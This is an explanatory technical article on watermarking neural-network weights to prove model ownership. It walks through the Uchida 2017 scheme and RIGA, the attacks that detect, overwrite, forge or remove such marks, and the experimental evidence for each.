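# Can Weight-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks Be Designed to Resist Removal?

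## What a model watermark is and what it must withstand

A watermark in a neural network is a secret signal that the owner puts into the model to recognise a copy later. The idea comes from digital media, where rights holders hide identifying marks in images, audio and video. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) applied it to neural networks, in what they believed was the first attempt to do so. Such a watermark is hard to protect because a thief who has copied the model's file can inspect every number in it, change any of them, and test whether the model still works.

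### Weights, layers, activations and loss

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers a from the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights W, sums the results, adds offsets b, and applies a simple non-linear function g, which gives g(Wa + b). The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, one for each unit, or neuron, in the layer. Activations change with the input, while the weights are fixed after training. The last layer gives the output, which for an image classifier is a score for each possible label.

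Training usually starts with random weights and compares the network's outputs on example data with the right answers. A formula called the loss measures the difference as a single number, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower that number, many thousands of times. Designers often add another term to the loss, called a regulariser, for instance to stop the weights from growing too large. Watermark designers also use a regulariser to embed the watermark in the weights.

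A network can carry a watermark with little loss of accuracy because it typically has far more weights than its task needs, so many different settings of the weights do the job about equally well. The owner only has to steer training towards a setting that also contains the mark. Altering the weights after training works much less well. When Uchida and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, embedding every bit of the message raised the test error from 8.04% to 10.57%, whereas embedding the mark during training left the error practically unchanged.

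### Why an owner would want one

A neural network is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) cites a figure of about $40 million for training GPT-4. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) considers a more ordinary case, in which a vendor's customer passes the model on in breach of the licence or resells it. An owner can also give each buyer a differently marked copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever leaked it.

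Companies sometimes dispute a model's origin. In July 2025, Huawei's AI research division denied that a version of its Pangu Pro language model had copied elements of an Alibaba model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). A day earlier, an entity called HonestAGI had posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two models can resemble each other for innocent reasons. A watermark would give an owner stronger evidence than resemblance, because it is a message that no independently trained model should contain.

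A watermark must survive changes to the weights, so a simple checksum of them is not enough. As Adi and colleagues note, a little further training changes the weights and the checksum no longer matches, even though the model still classifies correctly.

### A key in two parts

Wang and Kerschbaum (2021), in *RIGA*, and Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022), in *DICTION*, describe watermarks that need access to the model's internals with the same two-step scheme. The owner holds a secret key with two parts, k₁ and k₂. The first part selects some features q of the model with weights w, and the second part turns those features into a message m:

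q = g(w, k₁), then m = e(q, k₂).

In the simplest case, k₁ is the number of a layer, and the features are that layer's weights. The second part, k₂, can be a table of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message. To read a bit, the owner multiplies the features by the numbers in its row and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. Uchida and colleagues read their watermark this way. In later designs, the features may be activations that the model produces on secret inputs, and a second neural network may replace the table.

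To embed the mark, the owner trains the model on a combined loss, E₀ + λ·d, where E₀ is the ordinary loss for the task, d measures how far the message read out of the model is from the one the owner wants, and λ sets how much d counts relative to E₀. Some watermarks carry no message and can only be detected as present or absent.

### Why a wrong key matches about half the bits

If someone runs the reader with the wrong table of random numbers, or with the right table on a model that never carried the mark, each row yields a sum with random multipliers that is as likely to be positive as negative. Each bit is in effect a coin toss, so it matches the intended message half the time. For a 256-bit message, that means 128 matches on average, with a standard deviation of 8.

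Experiments support this. The reader built by Uchida and colleagues got 53.1% of the bits wrong on an unmarked network. Yao and colleagues tested randomly generated watermarks on models carrying their own design, and these matched 48.56% of the bits on one image dataset and 49.41% on another. The share of bits read wrongly is called the bit error rate. A rate of 50% means nothing is left of the watermark, whereas a rate of 100% would be as strong evidence of the watermark as a rate of 0%.

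The coin-toss picture also shows how much damage an owner can tolerate before a claim becomes doubtful. If a message has n bits and the owner allows up to t errors, a random key passes with probability (1/2ⁿ) · Σ C(n, i), where i runs from 0 to t and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits from n. Yao and colleagues use 256 bits and require at least 88.28% of them to match, which allows 30 errors. They put the chance of passing by luck below 1 in 2¹²⁸. The formula gives about 1 in 2¹²⁶, but the difference has no practical importance.

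All this assumes that nobody chose the key by looking at the weights. If someone did, the result can't be treated as random.

### Where the mark sits and how the owner reads it

*A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) divides watermarks into static and dynamic ones. The owner reads a static watermark from the stored weights, without running the model. The owner reads a dynamic watermark by running the model on chosen inputs, called the trigger set, and looking at the activations or outputs.

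White-box verification requires access to the model's internals, while black-box verification requires only queries. Static watermarks and dynamic watermarks read from activations are therefore always white-box, but dynamic watermarks read from outputs can be verified with queries alone. *SEW* (2026) likens embedding a black-box watermark to planting a backdoor: the owner trains the model to give particular outputs on particular inputs, and later checks whether a suspect model gives them too.

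Static and dynamic watermarks differ in how the owner reads them, but both are stored in the weights. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) describes static methods as embedding information in the model's internal structure, and dynamic ones as embedding it "into the model's behavior". But given the architecture, the weights determine everything a network does. If training has made it react oddly to a secret picture, some of its weights differ from what they would otherwise have been. Li and colleagues state explicitly that dynamic watermarks are also embedded through the weights.

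A watermark that the owner reads by running the model may still be detectable from the weights alone. Wang and Kerschbaum tested this on DeepSigns, a watermark read from activations. They trained a classifier on the weight distributions of marked and unmarked models, and it told the two apart with more than 90% accuracy. This is good evidence that the watermark leaves traces in the weights, but weaker evidence that an ordinary thief would find them, because the attacker in the test knew the training data, the architecture and which features carried the mark.

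### The thief's position

Most of this literature assumes a capable thief. Yao and colleagues assume that the thief has the marked model and the original training data, and knows which layers hold the watermark. Adi and colleagues assume that the thief also knows the watermarking method. The thief lacks the secret key and the computing power to train a comparable model from scratch. The thief also wants to preserve the model's accuracy, because the model is useless without it.

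The limit on computing power is necessary because anyone with unlimited computing power and data can train a fresh model without the mark, so no watermark is unremovable in an absolute sense. Adi and colleagues account for this in their definition of a mark that is hard to remove. If a procedure removes the mark within a given time and keeps the model's accuracy, the same procedure must also be able to turn any network into an equally accurate one in that time. A thief who could remove the mark could therefore have produced an equally accurate model just as quickly without stealing one.

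Experiments set rougher limits on how much computation the attacker can use. Yao and colleagues allow the attacker 100 passes over the data, half the 200 used to train their image classifiers. That is a severe test for a small classifier, but most thieves could not pay for half the training run of a model like GPT-4. Such results therefore probably overstate what a thief of a large model could do by brute force.

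The key may not stay secret, because proving ownership can mean showing it to someone. Adi and colleagues point out that with the early weight watermarks, the owner could use the key only once, since anyone who learns it can remove the mark. To keep the key secret, the owner needs either a judge who won't disclose it or a cryptographic protocol that proves ownership without revealing it.

### The attacks

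*Fine-tuning* means training the model further, usually on new data and without the watermark's term in the loss. *Pruning* means setting weights to zero, normally those with the smallest absolute values, so that the model needs fewer resources to run. People routinely do both for reasons unrelated to watermarks, so a watermark that cannot survive them is of little use. Uchida and colleagues considered fine-tuning the most likely attack, though often an unintentional one, because people frequently adapt a trained model to a similar task instead of training a new one from scratch.

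In *overwriting*, the attacker deliberately trains a second watermark into the model to destroy the first. The attack relies on the tendency of different messages to pull the same weights in conflicting directions. Yao and colleagues argue that adding a second mark without destroying the first achieves little, because the rightful owner can still produce a version with only the original mark, while the thief has no version with only the new one.

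A *function-preserving rewrite* changes a network's weights or layout while leaving every output the same. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, but it moves weights out of the positions the key refers to. This kind of attack needs no training and doesn't reduce accuracy. Uchida and colleagues protected their mark against simple reordering by averaging over the units that could be swapped. They warned that more thorough restructuring might make the mark undetectable, and left that problem to future work.

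In *forging*, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and makes up a key that appears to reveal a watermark nobody embedded, so two parties now claim ownership. This works because, as noted above, the attacker can choose a key after seeing the weights. For two existing designs, Yao and colleagues forged keys that matched 100% of the bits.

*Weight-level detection* means telling from the weights alone that a model carries a watermark. It is called *property inference* when the attacker uses a classifier trained on many marked and unmarked models, as in the DeepSigns test.

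In *distillation*, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the old one's outputs instead of copying its weights. Wang and Kerschbaum concede that a white-box watermark with no effect on the outputs cannot protect against this. They still see a use for such watermarks where query limits or the attacker's limited computing power make distillation infeasible.

### What the owner needs from a watermark

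Lists of requirements vary, but four matter most here. The first is that the marked model should be as accurate as an unmarked one. Another is robustness, which means that the owner can still read a message convincingly close to the original after an attacker without the key makes any change that preserves the model's accuracy.

Wang and Kerschbaum's paper defines covertness with a test in which the attacker receives either a marked or an unmarked model, chosen by a coin toss. The watermark is covert if no efficient procedure can correctly guess which kind it is noticeably more often than half the time.

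The owner also needs false claims to be rare. An unmarked model should almost never test positive, and an outsider should not be able to prepare a key that works on models they have never seen. Li and colleagues observe that designers can fairly easily ensure that an undamaged marked model always passes. Designers cannot eliminate false detections, but they can estimate the rate and keep it small. The owner can guard against forged keys without changing the model by committing to the key cryptographically and having the commitment timestamped, so that a key made up after the theft has too late a date.

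These requirements trade off against each other. The easiest way to make a bit robust is to spread it over many weights, but this soon leaves little room for other bits, so a longer message tends to reduce robustness or accuracy. Greater robustness probably reduces covertness too, since a stronger mark pushes the weights further from where ordinary training would have left them.

### Why detection matters to removal

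Covertness matters more than Wang and Kerschbaum suggest. They call it useful, because it may deter an attacker from trying to remove the mark, but not strictly necessary. A thief without the key can measure the model's accuracy after every change, but not the bit error rate. They also do not know whether the model was marked at all, and so whether removal is worth any risk to the model. If they stop too early, the owner can still identify the copy, and if they make more changes as a precaution, they may ruin the model.

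A detector takes away much of this uncertainty. It can show that a model contains a watermark and, if it works layer by layer, perhaps where the watermark is. Bellafqira and Coatrieux note that the attacker can also rerun the detector during the attack to check whether the model is still marked. The attacker can therefore tell when to stop without having the key.

A watermark that anyone can detect may still be hard to remove without harming the network's performance, if it is spread across weights that the network needs. Hiding a watermark does not protect it from every attack either. A thief can reorder the neurons of every layer in case one of the layers holds a watermark, because reordering does not reduce the model's accuracy.

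## The first weight watermark and the attack on its statistics

Many later static watermarks are based on the scheme that Uchida and colleagues published in 2017. It resists fine-tuning and pruning well, but within two years other researchers had detected it without the key and erased it. A small worked example shows which features of the scheme let them do so.

### How the scheme writes and reads a bit

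Uchida and colleagues watermarked image classifiers, which consist mainly of convolutional layers. Each such layer is a set of filters, small blocks of weights that the network slides across the image. The layer they used most has 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights each. The owner averages the 64 filters position by position, which turns 36,864 weights into a list w of 576 numbers and protects the mark against simple reordering of the filters.

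The key's table of random numbers is a matrix X, with entries from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sign of the sum sⱼ = Σ Xⱼᵢwᵢ gives bit j. A bare yes or no would not tell the training program which way to move the weights, so during training the owner passes each sum through a sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This gives a value y between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at s = 0. The embedding term is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions:

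E_R = −Σ [bⱼ ln yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) ln(1 − yⱼ)]

Here bⱼ is the bit the owner wants. E_R is the d in the combined loss, and λ was 0.01 in these experiments. The formula is that of a one-layer classifier, except that training adjusts the input, w, and keeps the multipliers in X fixed, instead of the reverse.

### A two-bit example

Suppose w = (0.1, −0.2, 0.05) and the first row of the key is (1, −1, 2). The weighted sum is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, the sigmoid gives 0.60, and the bit is 1. With the second row, (−1, 0.5, 1), the sum is −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.05 = −0.15, the sigmoid gives 0.46, and the bit is 0.

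Now suppose the owner wants the message 11, so the second bit is wrong. It adds −ln y, or about 0.77, to the embedding term. Training reduces this by moving w along the second key row itself, in proportion to the error 1 − y:

change in w = η · (1 − y) · (−1, 0.5, 1)

With a step size η of 0.2, w becomes (−0.007, −0.146, 0.157). The second sum is now 0.09, so the bit reads 1. The first sum also moves, from 0.40 to 0.45, because the two rows are not quite perpendicular. (This leaves out the first bit's own push, which acts along the first row in the same way.)

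Both bits are now right, but the embedding term has not reached its minimum. For a bit that should be 1, the penalty is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which keeps falling toward zero as s grows but never reaches it. The error 1 − y is 0.48 at s = 0.09, 0.12 at s = 2 and 0.007 at s = 5, so the push gets weaker but never changes direction. Larger sums need larger weights. The second key row has length 1.5, so a sum of 5 requires a w of length at least 5/1.5 = 3.3, more than 14 times its original length of 0.23. In a real layer, the increase is spread over hundreds of weights and the ordinary loss opposes it, but the weights still tend to grow.

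In the real classifier, the embedding term fell from 1.066 before marking to 0.000476 after. The size of the first figure suggests that both are averages per bit. If so, a typical sum ended up 7 or 8 away from zero.

That margin explains why the mark survives ordinary use so well. Uchida and colleagues trained a marked network a second time without the embedding term. The term's value nearly doubled but was still tiny, and every bit read correctly. All the bits also survived when they marked a network on one image collection and retrained it on another. The mark lost no bits when they set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero, and 2 out of 256 when they zeroed 80%, since small weights contribute little to the sums.

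### A trace in the spread of the weights

Uchida and colleagues knew that a watermark might be detectable in the weights, and they compared three kinds of key. When each row of the key selected a single weight, many weights grew large and the layer's histogram gained a peak near 2. When each row took the difference between two weights, training pushed the weights apart in both directions. A random key spreads each bit over all the weights, and it left the histogram looking much like an unmarked layer's. They chose the random key partly for this reason and left a more thorough search for traces to future work.

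Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, found that embedding changes the distribution of the weights enough for an attacker to detect the watermark and even derive the length of the message. This is possible because the standard deviation of the weights grows with the number of bits, as Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020) describe in *Adam and the Ants*. Each bit pushes w along its own random row. These pushes partly cancel, so T bits together move w only about √T times as far as one bit does.

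Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González also worked out how large the effect should be under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, when the key rows are perpendicular to each other. As long as the changes are small, their result simplifies to an added variance of about

(λμk/2)² · T/(FN)

where μ is the learning rate, k the number of training steps, F the number of filters and N the number of weights in the layer. Twice as many bits double the added variance, but twice as many steps quadruple it.

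In their test, the formula predicted a total variance of 0.001193 and they measured 0.001192. This match is only limited evidence for the formula, because the variance was already about 0.0012 before embedding. They stopped training as soon as all 256 bits read correctly, and by then the variance had barely changed. An owner who stops early can therefore leave very little trace in the variance, but the sums then lie close to zero, so the mark has little margin against later changes.

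The thief also needs something to compare the weights with. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González point out that the other layers of the same network suggest what shape the histogram should have, but not necessarily how wide it should be. A thief with a single stolen model is therefore at a disadvantage compared with a researcher who can train unmarked models for comparison.

### How the Adam optimiser makes the trace plainer

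Uchida and colleagues trained with SGD, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, a measure of how strongly the loss depends on that weight. Many developers prefer Adam, which often trains faster. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, so weights with large and small gradients move at about the same speed and differ only in direction.

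If the embedding term dominates and every message bit is 1, as in these experiments, a weight moves up or down depending on whether its column of the key sums to a positive or a negative number. About half the weights move up and half move down, all at nearly the same pace, so the histogram of weights splits into two spikes, one on either side of zero. *Adam and the Ants* takes its title from this, since the weights move together like ants on a trail. Li and colleagues call the change dramatic and easy for an attacker to detect.

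*Adam and the Ants* embedded a 256-bit watermark in the second layer of FFDNet, a network that removes noise from images. After 32,140 steps, the histogram of the weights had two spikes instead of its original single peak. With a smaller coefficient λ on the embedding term, the final histogram kept more of its original shape. The changes in the weights still formed two spikes, but a thief could see those only by comparing the model with a copy from before the embedding.

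An owner may still want to use Adam, because embedding with SGD and an ordinary random key lowered FFDNet's image quality by about 0.45 decibels, while Adam caused no significant loss. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González therefore proposed that the owner apply a secret rotation to the weights and their gradients before each Adam step, and rotate the weights back afterwards. Adam then evens out the speeds of the rotated numbers instead of those of the weights, and the spikes disappear.

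They also measured the benefit of hiding which layer carries the mark. Pruning 82% of the marked layer flipped only 2% of the watermark's bits but lowered image quality from about 32 decibels to 25. An attacker who did not know which layer was marked and pruned every layer equally hard lowered image quality to below 18 decibels.

### Why a second message can erase the first

Wang and Kerschbaum then removed the watermark by overwriting it without the owner's key. Uchida and colleagues had already seen this danger in a preliminary test, and Nagai, Uchida and colleagues examined it more fully in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They embedded a 256-bit watermark in layers of three sizes, then trained a second message into the same layer. The table shows the share of the original bits that were wrong afterwards.

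| Length of the new message | Layer with 576 averaged weights | Layer with 1,152 | Layer with 2,304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 30.9% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| 512 bits | 41.0% | 23.8% | 6.6% |
| 1,024 bits | 51.1% | 42.9% | 19.9% |
| 2,048 bits | 52.7% | 50.7% | 35.5% |

The attack barely reduced accuracy. For the two larger layers, the test error after the attack was between 7.35% and 7.96%, about the same as for unattacked marked networks.

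The damage depends mostly on the ratio of bits in the new message to averaged weights in the layer. When the ratio is 44%, the new message destroys between 20% and 31% of the old bits. At 89% it destroys between 36% and 43%, and at 178% nothing is left of the old mark. A new key the same size as the owner's did almost no harm in the largest layer, so Bellafqira and Coatrieux oversimplify when they write that the attacker's key only has to be at least as large as the owner's.

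The linear reader explains this pattern. Each old bit depends only on the component of w along that bit's key row. Embedding a new bit adds a multiple of another random row to w, which changes the old sum by that multiple times the dot product of the two rows. In the example above, w ended at (−0.007, −0.146, 0.157) and the second sum was 0.09. An attacker whose own key row is (1, 0, −1) and who wants a 1 there can add 0.1 times that row to w. The attacker's sum rises from −0.165 to 0.035, and the owner's falls from 0.09 to −0.11, so the owner's second bit is now wrong even though the attacker never saw the owner's key.

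In their later RIGA paper, Wang and Kerschbaum explain the weakness by saying that a random key is likely to be very similar to the original in some bit positions. This can't be quite right for single rows, because two random rows of 576 numbers are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/24 of the maximum. The damage comes from the combined effect of the new rows. On average, 256 of them cover 256/576, or 44%, of any old row's squared length, and 576 of them cover all of it. The changes they cause are random from the owner's point of view, so they strengthen some old bits and flip others. Once these changes outweigh the old margin, the error rate settles near 50%.

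The old message lost 31% of its bits because the attacker's training has no term that protects them. The weights had room for both messages. Some setting of w satisfies both as long as they have fewer bits in total than there are averaged weights, and here the two 256-bit messages had 512 bits for 576 averaged weights.

*Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (2018) gives error rates of 0.309, 0.41, 0.511 and 0.527 for overwriting this watermark. These match the four figures in the first column above, so they are probably not from an independent test. Wang and Kerschbaum ran their own comparison in the RIGA paper, and overwriting removed the mark there too.

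*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) argues that the attacker must know the watermarking algorithm and have suitable data, and that both requirements are usually impractical. The first is a weak objection, because Uchida and colleagues published their method and code. Data can be an obstacle for a thief, but the attacker may not need much. *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks* (2024) gave its attackers a tenth of the training data. The watermark could still reliably carry fewer bits after overwriting than after fine-tuning or pruning, because overwriting tampers with the mark directly while preserving the model's performance.

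Keeping the marked layer secret helps only a little because, as Nagai and colleagues note, an attacker can write new messages into several layers or all of them. An attacker who detects the watermark learns which layer is marked and can overwrite only that one. Detection also reveals the length of the old message, but this is probably less useful, since a long enough new message erases an old one of any length.

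### Which weaknesses belong to this design

The histogram changes because the loss Uchida and colleagues use to embed the mark keeps rewarding larger sums long after the bits are right. A long message or the Adam optimiser makes the change more conspicuous. An owner could instead use a loss that becomes flat once each sum has passed a chosen margin. In the much later static design by Yao and colleagues, the histograms of marked and unmarked weights are nearly indistinguishable. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the mark is covert, because a trained classifier detected DeepSigns, the activation-based watermark mentioned earlier, even though it changed the histogram less than the scheme of Uchida and colleagues did.

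Making a watermark harder to detect can also make it easier to remove. *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks* tested a more covert variant of the 2017 scheme and found that slight changes to the weights removed the message with negligible loss of performance.

Overwriting exploits two design choices. The first is the averaging of filters, which protects against reordering but leaves only 576 numbers for the attacker to disturb. Without averaging, a new 1,024-bit message would cover less than 3% of the directions available in the layer's 36,864 weights. The second is the linear reader, though linearity alone doesn't make a watermark vulnerable. DeepSigns uses the same kind of reader on activations, and in Wang and Kerschbaum's comparison it survived the overwriting that removed the 2017 watermark. They conjecture that its key, which includes secret inputs, is too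 complex for a random key to come close to it. A static watermark cannot use secret inputs, but its owner can keep secret which weights it reads.

Other weaknesses are harder for a static watermark to avoid. One is that reading the watermark depends on particular weights being in particular places. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, adding less than 5% dummy neurons pushed the error rate of the 2017 scheme above 50%.

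Nagai and colleagues tested distillation by training a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate a marked one. The new network's test error was 8.40%, against 8.05% for the original, and 54% of the watermark bits read from it were wrong. No choice of key or loss term would have preserved the watermark, because distillation does not copy the marked weights.

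## RIGA: training the watermark to be hard to detect

After detecting and erasing the 2017 watermark, Wang and Kerschbaum proposed RIGA ("robust white-box GAN watermarking"), a static watermark meant to withstand both attacks. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The first produces samples, such as pictures of faces, and the second learns to tell them from real ones. In RIGA, the samples are the weights of the model being watermarked, and the second network learns to tell them from the weights of unwatermarked models.

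### Three networks that train together

The owner first trains a set of unwatermarked reference models with the same task and architecture as the model to be watermarked. Wang and Kerschbaum used 500 for each task. The owner then trains the watermarked model together with two helper networks. A reader R turns the weights of the chosen layer into a message. A detector D turns the same weights into a score between 0 and 1, which should be high for unwatermarked weights and low for watermarked ones.

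In each round, the training program adjusts the detector to raise

ln D(w_ref) + ln(1 − D(w)),

where w_ref stands for the weights of a reference model and w for those of the marked model. It then holds the detector fixed and adjusts w to lower

E₀(w) + λ₁·d(m, R(w)) − λ₂·ln D(w).

The first two terms are the usual combined loss, which keeps the model accurate while embedding the owner's message m. The third is new and penalises weights that the detector classifies as marked. The penalty, −ln D(w), is 4.6 when the detector's score D(w) is 0.01, but only 0.69 when the score is 0.5, which means the detector can't distinguish marked from unmarked weights. Wang and Kerschbaum set λ₁ to 0.01 and λ₂ to 0.1.

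The program retrains the detector in every round on the current weights, so the detector improves along with the model. Training can stop once the detector gives marked and unmarked weights nearly the same score and the model is accurate. The owner keeps the reader as the second part of the key and no longer needs the detector.

Wang and Kerschbaum write that this technique "provably" makes a watermark more covert. Their argument uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another by moving probability. If the distance between marked and unmarked weights were zero, the two distributions would be identical and no detector could do better than chance. This is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee the result. The distance is too hard to compute for long lists of weights, so the detector network has to approximate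 it, and a small network can miss differences that another would find. The detector also receives only one marked model at a time, which is a single point rather than a distribution.

### Why the detector sees sorted weights

The program sorts the weights by value before passing them to the detector. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the outputs, so training from random weights is as likely to produce one order as another. Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned* (2022) that a classifier given the weights in their stored order has to find the same pattern in a different arrangement for each model.

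Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, measured how much sorting helps. They looked for malicious backdoors by training a linear classifier on the weights of clean and tampered models. They evaluated it by AUC, the probability that it scores a random tampered model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On two sets of image classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 and from 0.44 to 0.90. On models fine-tuned from a common starting point, whose neurons were presumably already lined up, sorting lowered the AUC, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80.

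Sorting keeps every weight's value but discards its position, so the detector receives the equivalent of a very fine histogram. The watermark reader uses the weights in their original order, so the message can depend on information the detector lacks. In the earlier two-bit example, the weights (0.1, −0.2, 0.05) and the key row (1, −1, 2) gave a sum of 0.4 and the bit 1. The same weights in the order (−0.2, 0.1, 0.05) give −0.2 and the bit 0, although the sorted list is identical.

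Bellafqira and Coatrieux object that RIGA's aims are somewhat contradictory, because the marked weights must stay close to unmarked ones and still produce a different message. The conflict is milder than they suggest, since the weights only have to resemble unmarked ones after sorting.

### A reader that learns

RIGA's reader is a neural network with three layers, which replaces the table of random numbers in the 2017 scheme. In each round, the program adjusts it to lower

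d(m, R(w)) + d(m_r, R(w_ref)),

where m_r is a random message that the owner assigns to each reference model. With the first term alone, the reader could learn to ignore its input and always give m, and the owner would find the watermark in every model. The second term prevents this.

One reason for the change is capacity. A linear reader works poorly when the message has more bits than the layer has weights to adjust, whereas a trained reader can also be adjusted to fit the message. Wang and Kerschbaum embedded 256-bit messages and a colour logo of 128 × 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers. However, much of the logo is probably stored in the reader, and the model's weights only have to trigger its output. The other reason is security, since several layers of secret weights should be harder to guess or imitate than one random matrix.

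Because RIGA's owner fits the key, a trained reader, to the weights, the coin-toss argument about false matches no longer applies, and only experiments can show how the reader behaves on other people's models. Wang and Kerschbaum had two owners embed the same logo in separately trained models with the same architecture, data and settings. The first owner's reader produced only an extremely blurred image from the second owner's model. This is reassuring, but it is much weaker evidence than the astronomically small odds of a false match with a random key.

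Forging a watermark is also very similar to embedding one in RIGA. Yao and colleagues describe how an attacker can freeze a model and train a key until the key extracts any chosen message. A model owner using RIGA trains the key in much the same way, but trains the model's weights too. RIGA therefore relies on the timestamped commitment described earlier to rule out forgeries.

### The property inference experiment

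Wang and Kerschbaum tested RIGA on three kinds of network. LeNet, a small classifier, recognised handwritten digits. Inception-V3, a larger one, classified photographs of faces by gender. An LSTM, a type of network for sequences such as text, rated food reviews. A 256-bit watermark changed average accuracy from 97.92% to 97.8% on the digits, from 95.05% to 96.15% on the faces and from 83.89% to 83.33% on the reviews. They attribute the gain on the faces to the extra loss terms, which can act as regularisers.

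They then ran the property inference test already mentioned for DeepSigns, in which the attacker had the training data, the architecture and the location of the mark, but not the reader. They applied it to the 2017 scheme, RIGA and DeepSigns, each with and without the hiding term. In each case, they trained 1,024 watermarked and 1,024 unwatermarked models, extracted the features from each, and trained a new detector to tell the two groups apart. They tested the detector on another 100 models of each kind.

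Without hiding, the detector's accuracy on the digit classifiers rose above 95% within ten passes over the training data. It did worst on DeepSigns, for which Wang and Kerschbaum also give a lower bound of 90%. With hiding, accuracy rarely exceeded 60% for any scheme. The results on the other two tasks were similar.

Hiding the watermark clearly works against this attack, but some trace of it probably remained. Guessing on 200 test models would give an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so the detector's 60% is almost three standard deviations above chance. The trace would be of little use to a thief with one stolen model. If the model was as likely to be marked as not, a positive result from a detector that is right 60% of the time would raise the odds that it is marked from 1:1 to only 3:2.

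### Overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning

In the overwriting test, the attacker again knew everything except the reader's parameters and trained new watermarks into the marked layer. Some were the same size as the owner's, and others were larger, up to 512 bits or a 256 × 256 pixel logo. For the 256-bit watermarks, the bit error rate stayed at 0 on all three tasks.

Wang and Kerschbaum attribute this to the complexity of the key, as they do for DeepSigns. But an attacker who uses RIGA's own method also trains a new reader, and if that reader does much of the adapting, the attack may barely change the weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because overwriting with the other schemes gave very similar results. Still, results can depend heavily on the test set-up. DeepSigns survived overwriting in this comparison, but Bellafqira and Coatrieux later found that overwriting erased it. They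 did not repeat the test on RIGA.

RIGA also resisted fine-tuning. Wang and Kerschbaum started with the original learning rate and doubled it every ten passes over the data. Moderately high rates temporarily lowered the model's accuracy without noticeably changing the bit error rate, and the highest rates destroyed the model. They also tried REFIT, a removal method that starts with a much higher learning rate and gradually lowers it. In many runs, it never made more than 15% of the bits wrong. When it did, accuracy was close to random guessing, at about 10% on the ten digits, 50% on the two genders and 20% to 23% on the reviews, which have five possible ratings. These accuracies are from the point where the errors passed 15%, so they would not show whether a model recovered later, as the learning rate fell.

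The pruning results look even stronger. On the digits and faces, the watermark survived when Wang and Kerschbaum removed up to 99% of the weights, starting with the smallest. Removing the largest weights first ruins the model sooner, but the watermark's error rate was still negligible after they had removed more than 95% of the weights. They take this to mean that no particular subset of the weights holds too much of the message.

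These results could also reflect a flaw in the reader. If the marked layer lost a similar share of its weights, the reader output the owner's message from an input that was almost all zeros. It might then output the same message for an equally pruned model that was never watermarked. During training, the reader learned to output random messages for intact reference models, and the test with the two owners also used intact models. A high survival rate under extreme pruning is therefore weak evidence of ownership until someone tests the reader on pruned models that were never watermarked.

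The network that reads the watermark also requires a fixed number of weights in a fixed order. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* reports that changing the number or order of the weights can disable this network without changing the model's outputs.

### Whether another detector would find the mark

In the property inference experiment, the attacker trained a new detector on models that had already gone through the hiding procedure, which is a harder test than reusing the owner's detector. But Wang and Kerschbaum describe only one detector design, the three-layer network, and use the same symbol for the owner's detector and the attacker's. The experiment shows that a watermark trained against this kind of detector is hard for the same kind to find. Their definition of covertness is much stricter, because it requires the watermark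 to be hard to detect with any efficient procedure.

A stronger kind of detector already existed. Wang and Kerschbaum justify sorting by citing a 2018 study of property inference that tried both a sorting method and a set-based one. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that the set-based method did better, with accuracies between 85% and 100%. The set-based method treats a layer as an unordered collection of neurons but keeps each neuron's weights together. Sorting a whole layer mixes weights from different neurons, so RIGA's hiding term does not suppress patterns within neurons, and a watermark could leave a trace there. It is unclear how much an attacker would gain from a set-based detector, since Huster and colleagues tried several other ways of making their backdoor detector ignore neuron order and none reliably beat plain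 sorting.

The experiments by Stock and colleagues give the best indication of whether hiding something from one detector also hides it from others. They tried to conceal facts about the training data, such as the ratio of men to women, rather than a watermark. They adjusted finished models until a classifier could no longer tell from the weights which of two properties the data had. This lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. It worked very well against that classifier, but other classifiers of the same type could still identify the property from the weights of most of the models.

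Stock and colleagues then adjusted 200 digit-recognition models against 15 such classifiers in turn and tested them with five new ones, repeating this with different groupings of the 20 classifiers. On average, the new classifiers were right about as often as if they had guessed, but some still confidently gave the right answer for most or even all of the 200 models, while others had switched to the wrong answer. Stock and colleagues also found that two classifiers trained in the same way on the same models relied on quite different weights.

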